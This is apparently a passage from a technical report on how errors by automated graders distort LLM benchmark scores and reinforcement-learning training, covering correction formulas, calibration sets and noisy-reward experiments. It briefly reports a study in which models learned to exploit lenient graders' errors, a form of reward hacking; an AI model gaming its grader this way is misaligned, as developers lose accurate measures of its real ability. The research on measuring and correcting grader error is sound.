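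The chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence under exact-match labels (lower is better), but 0.103 higher under human labels for the same 141 answers (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Using exact match instead of human labels therefore shifted the difference by 0.342 and reversed which method scored better.

With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did, and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this problem. When Feng and colleagues adjusted it so that both approaches let through about the same number of answers, the chosen rules let through 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence.

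A second study with 255 new questions gave a weaker result. This time Feng and colleagues chose one rule for all the models and benchmarks, and grading by exact match led them to isotonic regression. On 144 answers, it was 0.121 better than raw confidence by exact match but 0.017 worse by human labels. The interval for the human-label difference runs from −0.031 to 0.060, so the two rules may be equally good. If the 32 cases in which the model declined to answer count as failures, the difference grows to 0.051 and its interval excludes zero. Exact match clearly distorted the comparison in both studies, but only the first shows convincingly that it led to a worse choice.

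A grader's average error isn't enough to predict whether using it will lead to the wrong choice of rule, because it also matters which answers the grader gets wrong. In the first study, every LLM judge's scores led to the same choice as the human labels when all the answers were pooled. But a five-point judge's scores led to the wrong choice for Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. When Feng and colleagues shuffled that judge's errors among answers with the same human label, keeping the number and size of the errors unchanged, only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong choice.

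There is little evidence so far that a more accurate grader leads to a better choice of rule. FactForm's grades identified the best rule on the answers from both studies, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop it. On the 998 new EVOUNA answers, FactForm and six of the eight existing graders led to isotonic regression. Platt scaling was slightly better when measured against human labels, with a Brier score 0.002 lower. Only exact match and token F1, the two strictest graders, led to a clearly worse choice, with a Brier score 0.042 higher than the best rule's.

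## Correcting a reported score for grader errors

Anyone who knows a grader's L and S can work backwards from a reported score to the true accuracy. Since R = L + J·A, subtracting L and dividing by J gives

A = (R − L) / (1 − L − S)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

For the fire-safety judge, R is 62.1%, L is 3.2% and S is 15.0%. The estimate is 0.589 / 0.818, or 72.0%, which must match the human labels because L and S came from the same answers. The formula is useful when the judge grades answers that nobody has labelled. In Chae and colleagues' main results, the judge gave GPT-4o 59.0% with the relevant statutes and HyperCLOVA-1.5B, a small Korean model, 6.8% without any. If L and S are the same for these answers, the correction raises GPT-4o's score to 68.2% and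 lowers HyperCLOVA-1.5B's to 4.4%.

The formula corrects only the average score. It doesn't identify which answers the judge graded wrongly, and it treats the human labels as correct.

### Calibration sets

Researchers normally estimate L and S from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Only the incorrect answers can be used to estimate L, and only the correct ones to estimate S, so the set must contain enough of both.

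*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how the correction can fail. It used a judge to check whether recommended films and products existed in a catalogue. For the films, people had found only three recommendations that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

The uncertainty in L and S carries over into the corrected score. If the grader marks n answers, and the calibration set has m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

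[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − A)² L(1 − L)/m₀ + A² S(1 − S)/m₁] / J²

The three terms in the brackets account for random variation in the graded answers, in L and in S. Dividing by J² enlarges all three.

Suppose the reported 62.1% came from 1,000 answers, and people label another 50 drawn at random, finding 36 correct and 14 incorrect. The judge rejects 5 of the correct answers and accepts 1 of the incorrect ones, so S is 13.9% and L is 7.1%. The corrected score is 69.6%, with a 95% interval from 57.7% to 81.5%. The usual interval around the raw score, which does not account for grading errors, runs from 59.1% to 65.1% and excludes the true score of 72%.

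In a set this small, a single label can change the estimate noticeably. The estimate would be 72.1% if the judge had accepted none of the 14 incorrect answers, and 66.6% if it had accepted two. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 64.4% and 74.8%. Having the judge grade a million answers instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the interval, because with 50 labels nearly all of the uncertainty comes from L and S.

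### How many labels, and of which kind

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this interval for small calibration sets by adding one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate L and S. Without this adjustment, a judge that accepted none of 14 wrong answers would have an estimated L of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. In the example above, the adjusted interval is slightly wider, from 55.5% to 83.2%.

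They tested the method in simulations with L at 30%, S at 10%, 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at the few accuracies where lenient and strict errors nearly cancel out.

For the same judge, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval under 10 points wide when the reported accuracy is 30%. This case is unusually favourable because the reported accuracy equals L, which implies a true accuracy of zero, so the interval is cut off on one side. For a model that is right half the time, the variance formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 640 labels.

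The choice of which answers to label also affects the interval. Lee and colleagues show that, when L and S are small, the shortest interval comes from labelling incorrect and correct answers in roughly the ratio

m₀ / m₁ = (1/R − 1) × √(L/S)

Their procedure starts with about ten answers of each kind, roughly estimates L and S, and uses the estimates to divide the remaining labels. For the fire-safety judge, it would assign 200 labels to about 156 correct and 44 incorrect answers, because S contributes most of the uncertainty. The interval would be about 16% shorter than with 100 of each. A random sample would contain about 144 correct and 56 incorrect answers and give an interval almost as short, so the procedure helps most when a random sample would be badly unbalanced.

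A developer with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the accuracy that the labels show, which can be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. If L and S are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both must be below about 15% for the judge to improve precision at all, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers. If both are 10%, the correction improves precision only for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%.

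Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. None was accurate enough to improve on using the human votes alone. Predicting a stranger's preference is much harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so answer graders should meet the condition more often.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating L and S. It takes the judge's reported accuracy and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) in the calibration set. In the example with 50 labels, people accepted 36 answers (72%) and the judge accepted 32 (64%), so PPI adds 8 points to the reported 62.1% and gives 70.1%.

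A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts. If H is the human accuracy on the calibration set and R_c is the judge's score on the same answers, the estimate is

A = H + λ(R − R_c)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. That λ is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts carry little information, and it is 0.66 in the example. The table compares the methods on the same data, with simple intervals for every method.

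| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 1,000 answers | 62.1% | 59.1% to 65.1% |
| 50 human labels alone | 72.0% | 59.6% to 84.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 69.6% | 57.7% to 81.5% |
| PPI | 70.1% | 60.3% to 79.9% |
| PPI++ | 70.7% | 62.1% to 79.4% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering is general. With a large random calibration set and an imperfect judge that does better than chance, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible from the same data. The size of the gap depends on J. In their simulations with L and S both at 40%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

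Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. These judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, far below the fire-safety judge's 0.82, so the difference in width between the two methods would be much smaller for a good answer grader.

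PPI++ adds little precision when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits LLM judges of how AI affects occupations, found that ordinary PPI with such judges produced estimates with up to 1.8 times the standard deviation of estimates from the human labels alone. Tuning λ removed this added variance, but the estimates were then only about as precise as those from the human labels. With very few labels, the choice of λ is also unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 labels.

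### When the calibration answers differ from the test

PPI requires the average difference between human and judge labels to be the same in the calibration set as in the test set. That difference is S·A − L(1 − A), so it changes with accuracy even if L and S stay the same. Suppose L is 30%, S is 10%, and the model is right on half of the test questions but on 75% of easier calibration questions. The two kinds of error cancel on the calibration set, so PPI makes no correction and gives 60% instead of the true 50%. Rogan–Gladen gives 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and their simulations show the same pattern.

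This advantage depends on L and S staying the same when the questions get easier, which they often don't. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on the full set, then applied the correction to subsets that were easier for the judges. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%.

The estimate is negative when R is below L and exceeds 100% when R is above 1 − S. An estimate slightly outside the 0–100% range can be due to chance, but one far outside it usually means that the error rates don't apply to the answers being graded. Software that silently replaces these estimates with 0 or 100% hides evidence of this mismatch.

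Even a well-run correction can depend on an untested assumption of this kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. People labelled 164 pairs to check it. The model missed 9 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The study recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, so its intervals include the uncertainty in both. But every labelled pair included a comment from an AI reviewer, so the study had to assume that the error rates were the same when both comments came from human reviewers.

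### Using another model's error rates

Labelling answers from every model is expensive, so a developer may estimate L and S on one model and use them to correct the scores of others. If the judge's true rates for model 1 are L₁ and S₁, but the correction uses model 2's rates, Fiedler shows that model 1's corrected score is wrong by

[(1 − A₁)(L₁ − L₂) − A₁(S₁ − S₂)] / J₂

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, unequal strict errors turned Model 1's true lead of five points over Model 2 into a deficit of 3.4 points. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates for Model 2 gives 71.3% for Model 1 and 75.0% for Model 2, so the deficit grows to 3.7 points.

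Applying the same L and S to both models divides the reported gap between their scores by J. This restores the true gap if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. If the grader has reversed the ranking, the correction leaves it reversed and widens the gap.

The MMLU-Pro biology questions show how serious this can be. Fiedler set aside a third of them for calibration. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

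| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | – |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

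Using Qwen's rates to correct both models' scores more than doubled the wrong difference between them, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the formula divides by J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers. The interval for Gemma 3's corrected score ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++ used no more labels than the correction with shared rates and identified the better model, but it overstated that model's lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

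PPI++ avoids the worst error only because it has labels for each model. Fiedler proves that if a developer reuses one model's labels for another, only λ = 1/J removes the bias. With that value, PPI++ gives the same result as Rogan–Gladen.

Testing whether J differs between two models gives limited protection, because a test with too few labels can miss a real difference. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma 3 truly led by 0.3 points, but it trailed by 4.6 points in the raw scores. The shared correction increased that deficit to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

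Comparisons between systems with similar success rates are the most vulnerable to changes in a grader's error rates. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines a judge that grades successive versions of an AI agent. When two versions succeed about equally often, the judge's errors can't shrink the true difference between them by much, so most of the error in the comparison comes from any change in the judge's error rates between versions. Error rates measured on the old version can't correct for that change.

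### Graders that report nothing

A correction also fails if the grader never gives one of its two verdicts. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A positive result here is a reported defect instead of an accepted answer, so the reported rate is zero and the formula gives −L/J, which is zero or negative whatever the true rate.

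The judge had often detected the defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check's result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. No statistical correction could recover the information in those notes from the final verdicts. The same would be true of an answer grader that rejected every response because its extraction program never found an answer.

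Estimates are also fragile when a grader misses most of what it should detect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a check that flags 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the defective ones, the estimated defect rate is 50% with no false alarms, but 33% if the check flags 5% of sound conversations. They had not measured the false alarm rate, so they present these figures only as illustrations.

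### What to disclose

A corrected score is only as credible as the error rates used to compute it, so readers need to know how those rates were measured. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for reinforcement learning, and much of it applies equally to benchmarks. The table combines the protocol's items on graders with Fiedler's advice on corrected scores.

| Item to report | Reason |
|---|---|
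| The grader's name, version and configuration, including the prompt or extraction settings | Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of Xin's rewrites |
| L and S, with intervals, on the evaluated model's own outputs | Rates from another model can reverse a comparison or make it worse |
| The number of correct and incorrect answers labelled, and how they were chosen | The intervals depend on both counts |
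| The share of responses with no valid verdict | A crash can look like a rejection |
| Results on empty or manipulated answers, for LLM judges | Ordinary samples contain too few to reveal the weakness |
| Both raw and corrected scores, with the method of correction | Readers can check the calculation or apply another method |

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring L and S at both the start and the end of training, because the model's answers change during training. They also ask for separate details of the evaluation grader and the grader that gave the rewards. Fiedler adds that a comparison of models should include the difference in J between them. If J is low or the difference is large, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method with the best-looking result.

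Invalid verdicts must be treated the same way in the calibration set and the test. If a grader accepts 621 of 1,000 responses and returns no verdict on 50, the score is 62.1% when those 50 count as rejections and 65.4% when they are left out. Either method is defensible, but an S calculated by counting missing verdicts as rejections cannot correct a score that leaves them out.

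## Random grader errors in reinforcement learning

In training, a wrong verdict changes the model as well as its score, and how much the model changes depends on the kind of error. This section mainly covers random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a response is correct. Some of the studies below also trained models with wrong reference answers or real checkers, which produce errors that follow a pattern.

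### From verdicts to updates

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the calculation at the start of the report. A response's advantage, calculated from its reward r, determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (r − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

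The table uses the example from the start of the report, a group of eight responses, two of which are correct. The last column is the average advantage of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, which measures how strongly the update favours correct answers.

| Grader's verdicts | Accepted responses | Rejected responses | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
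| One correct response rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| One wrong response accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 | 1.72 |

Both errors weaken the signal, but the update still favours correct answers on average.

### Why J sets the strength of the signal

With random errors, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 − S and a wrong one earns L. The difference is 1 − S − L, which is J. Subtracting the group's average from both leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

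expected advantage of correct − expected advantage of wrong = J / σ

where σ = √(R(1 − R)) and R is the share of responses that the grader accepts, L + J·A. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for large groups. It also holds within any single group if L and S are that group's own error rates. In the second row of the table, S is 50%, J is 0.5 and σ is 0.33, which gives 1.51.

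Two graders with the same J can give signals of different strength, because L and S affect σ differently. The next table compares a perfect grader with two graders that have a J of 0.9, one making only lenient errors and the other only strict ones.

| True accuracy on the question | No errors | L = 10% | S = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.89 | 9.53 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
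| 90% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 2.29 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 9.53 | 2.89 |

Lenient errors do more damage than strict errors when the policy's accuracy is below 50%, equal damage at 50%, and less above it.

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers a grader accepts can be wrong, as on hard benchmarks. If the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers (L = 10%) gives about nine in ten of its rewards to wrong answers. A grader that makes only strict errors never rewards a wrong answer.

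With eight responses per group, only 7.7% of groups would contain a correct response, and a perfect grader would give the rest no weight. If the grader accepted 10% of wrong responses (L = 10%), more than half of the all-wrong groups would contain at least one accepted response and so affect training. About 87% of the groups that changed the policy would then have no correct response. If the grader instead rejected 10% of correct responses (S = 10%), the share of groups that affect training would fall only from 7.7% to 7.0%.

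Random lenient errors reward different wrong answers each time, so they don't consistently push the policy towards any one of them. Sampling more responses averages out the noise, but the developer has to pay for them.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues also model how a question's accuracy changes during training. In their simplest version, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, A changes at a rate proportional to

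(J / σ) × A²(1 − A)²

If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, however small J is. If J is zero, accuracy drifts without direction, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. Errors that leave J positive slow training but don't change the accuracy it approaches, which Rad and colleagues describe as affecting the "rate" and not the "fate" of learning. The formula also implies that accuracy can't improve on a question the policy never answers correctly, because A is zero.

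They tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They graded each program with unit tests, which run it on set inputs and check the results, and then flipped some verdicts at random. They trained on 10,239 problems with eight responses per problem and repeated each setting five times. The scores are the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

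| J | L | S | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model scored about 12.8% before training. It improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative.

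Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with strict errors scored 1.4 points higher. That fits the formula for σ, since the model solved few of the problems. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with an S of 70% and 0.68 with an L of 70%. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their prediction for the end of training, when nearly all responses are correct. But they predict that the model's remaining errors disappear faster when S is zero, which would favour lenient errors.

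The experiment confirms that the sign of J matters. It does not confirm that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy ones were still 2 to 6 points behind the clean one.

The theory allows for a permanent loss of accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, which many developers add to discourage the policy from moving far from the original model. Training then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the final accuracy is lower too. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment.

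### Which error does more damage

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that strict errors steadily reduce accuracy while a moderate rate of lenient errors helps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with L and S each at six levels from 0 to 50% and with 8, 16 or 32 responses per question. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model and fitted a quadratic equation to the final scores.

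Their equations only partly support this. The table shows the predicted change in final accuracy, in percentage points, when a grader makes only one kind of error.

| Errors | 1.5-billion model | 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| L = 30% | +8.5 | −6.1 |
| S = 30% | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| L = 50% | +4.9 | −14.1 |
| S = 50% | +2.6 | −9.7 |

For the larger model, strict errors alone raise the predicted score almost as much as lenient errors do. Strict errors steadily lower the score only when the lenient error rate, L, is already around 30%. For the smaller model, lenient errors lower the predicted score more than strict errors do.

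The apparent benefit of errors may come from fitting a quadratic equation. If accuracy stays roughly level at moderate error rates and then falls steeply as L and S both approach 50%, the fitted curve will bulge above the level part. Each combination was run only once, so chance could also explain some of the apparent benefit. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the best setting they found.

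The difference between the two models matches the formula for σ. The equations give the larger model an accuracy of 61% to 68% with a perfect grader, a range where strict errors should do more damage. They give the smaller model 40% to 53%, where lenient errors should do about as much damage or more. Rad and colleagues' model was right less than a quarter of the time, and lenient errors did it more damage. The two studies may therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest, although the differences are small and the setups also differed in other ways.

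Research on other tasks has mostly found lenient errors more harmful than strict ones. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) trained policies to reach a goal. Performance fell sharply as lenient errors increased but held up much better under strict ones. Success is usually rare early in such training, so this result also fits the formula. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found that lenient graders did more damage per unit of error, but its models could learn to exploit some of those errors.

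Mitsuhashi and colleagues also asked whether more computation can make up for a poor grader. In their equations, doubling the number of responses per question adds 3.4 points for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller one. They conclude that this cannot close the gap left by a poor grader. In a supplementary test, however, the larger model did better with 64 responses and error rates of 30% than with 4 responses and a perfect grader. More computation can evidently compensate for errors, though in this case it took 16 times as many responses. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, so a lasting gap would not contradict Rad and colleagues' theory.

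### How much random error training can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the verdicts on randomly chosen questions, so that every correct response to those questions got a reward of 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with no reversals. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were reversed (J = 0).

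Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that most of the rise from 5% to 72% did not depend on the verdicts, which makes it weaker evidence of tolerance than it appears. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and it still reached 70.2%. Its score later fell because its responses grew so long that they ran out of space before the final answer. Correct verdicts therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of them removed 3.8 of those points.

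Lv and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining, its training on large amounts of text. If so, tolerance for grader errors would vary between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the grades reversed on only 30% of questions, even though a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that Qwen and Llama models respond differently to weak rewards. Further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen, so the difference probably comes from the training data and not the model's design.

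Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well training tolerates grader errors on simple Python problems. Their reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for responses without a code block. They trained Qwen3 8B several times at each error rate and measured its average reward on 90 other problems. Without added errors, the average was 0.890. It fell by less than 0.01 when they reversed all the results for 20% of groups, by 0.02 at 30%, and by much more at 40% and above.

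Those averages are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the improvement was also unrelated to program correctness. Plesner and colleagues never altered the penalty for a missing code block, so a model could learn the required format from that penalty alone.

The way they added errors also matters. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its exact negative. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is

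(1 − p) × advantage − p × advantage = (1 − 2p) × advantage

Reversing the grades in 20% of groups leaves 60% of the training signal on average. Reversal has no effect on a group of all-wrong responses, because every response gets 1 instead of 0 and the advantages stay at zero. But independent errors on individual responses can give some wrong answers in such a group higher rewards than others.

Plesner and colleagues found that errors on individual responses did more damage than whole-group errors, although Lv and colleagues had argued that individual errors would barely matter. At an error rate of 10%, whole-group reversals reduced the best reward by about one point or less for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, while reversing single responses or single test results reduced it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

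Real graders' errors probably fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although question difficulty may explain part of it. An experiment that reverses whole groups could therefore make a real grader with the same error rate look safer than it is.

Testing whole-group errors also cannot show whether lenient or strict errors are worse. The rewards in a group are all 0 if the grader wrongly rejects every correct response, and all 1 if it wrongly accepts every wrong one. Either way, the group has no effect on training, as Plesner and colleagues point out about their own test of unequal error rates.

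### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training tolerates frequent errors. They argue that a rule-based checker's errors are not random, because it compares every response to a question with the same reference answer. If that reference is wrong, the checker produces the same wrong verdicts each time the question comes up.

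Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported large gains even from training a model on supposedly wrong reference answers. The references were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that had been marked wrong. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand, 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases a checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify and an LLM judge to remove every reference that might be correct. This cut the data by 16.4% and left 12,769 questions.

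After training on the remaining wrong references, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on the American Mathematics Competitions than after training on correct ones. It did no better than when it was rewarded for any response that contained a boxed answer. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

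J helps to explain why a wrong reference is worse than a random error. On a question with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every correct answer, so S is 100% and J equals −L. Training on that question therefore favours the wrong reference answer whenever the policy produces it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often produced these answers because they were its own mistakes, and its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with correct ones.

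Using random whole numbers as references did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training. The formula doesn't predict this, because L and J are both close to zero when the policy almost never guesses the number. One possible cause is the large advantage a response gets when it matches by luck. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single accepted response has an advantage of 3.87.

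They found similar losses from human mistakes. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, they corrected 372 faulty entries. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one.

The studies found similar losses but described them differently. In Lv and colleagues' study, reversing the grades on 40% of questions lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. They called this robust because the model still gained 67 points from training. Zhu and Kang found a loss of more than 3 points on the same benchmark when half of the references were wrong, and called such data destructive because clean data did better. The studies used different models and algorithms, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But a developer who wants the best possible model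 should compare noisy training with clean training, rather than with the untrained model.

### Errors by real checkers

Ordinary strict errors can make training less effective. Xu and colleagues developed TinyV, the small language model that rechecks a rule-based checker's rejections. They audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. Correcting such errors during training raised the score from 51.82 to 54.46.

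The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not the strict error rate, S. Assuming no lenient errors, S would be 28% if the checker rejected half of all responses and 11% if it rejected a quarter. The strict errors also aren't random, because they depend on how the model writes its answers. A policy might learn to avoid some of them by changing its format, which would limit the damage, but it might also stop using correct methods that produce answers in less common forms.

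Tests of computer programs are often too lenient. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared training on a set of programming tests with training on a stricter set. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but the trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. Of the rewarded programs, 8.8% passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and a detailed audit found that just under half of these were wrong. The model was rewarded for wrong programs without learning to write more of them, so the main effect was a misleading reward curve.

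### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows L and S may be able to correct the rewards instead of the grader. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for random errors.

Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − L) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. With L at 10% and S at 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect grader. Individual rewards vary more, however, and this variation grows as J approaches zero.

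The forward correction gives an accepted response a weight of S and a rejected one a weight of −(1 − S). In the same example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7. The difference between these averages is J, so the update points in the right direction but is smaller. This method needs an estimate of S but not of L, and it doesn't divide by J.

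Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics, and that the forward version was more stable when errors were frequent. Without a correction, the damage could extend beyond mathematics. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.9 instead of 73.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

GRPO can cancel both corrections because they only shift or rescale the original rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change of scale. If L and S are the same for every response in a group, a correction can change the result only if the developer applies it after this normalization or leaves out part of the normalization.

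The results may also depend on other parts of the training setup. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested a similar correction by reversing verdicts on individual responses to GSM8K and MATH questions. Without the correction, errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and error rates. But these runs lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points in a short test, so its absence may explain part of the loss.

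Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong reference answers and gave it the true error rates. With half of the references wrong, neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct references. A correction based on average error rates cannot work here because J is 1 on the questions with correct references and zero or negative on the others. The developer would need to know which references were wrong, and could then fix or remove them.

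### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* appears to contradict the theory. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should not favour correct answers.

Some of the gain may come from the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues questioned. The gain would be about 6 points if measured from the standardised score of 64.3%, though the trained model might also have scored higher in the standardised evaluation.

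Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which in GRPO usually stops rewarding an increase in a word's probability once the probability reaches about 1.2 times its previous value. A word with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 never does, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Over many random rewards, they argue, this difference strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Random rewards would then help this model only because one of its habits happens to be useful, which fits the finding that other model families often showed no gain.

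Other experiments suggest that clipping alone isn't enough. Rad and colleagues also used clipping, but their model gained only 0.6 points on programming when J was zero. Lv and colleagues' model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, although reversing every reward for a question differs from rewarding each response at random.

Zhu and Kang's reanalysis concerns a different result in the same paper, so it does not settle the matter. Correct answers among the supposedly wrong references could help explain why training on those references worked, but random rewards do not use references. Zhu and Kang also tested random numbers as references, but a checker given such a reference rejects almost every answer, while random rewards go to correct and wrong answers equally often.

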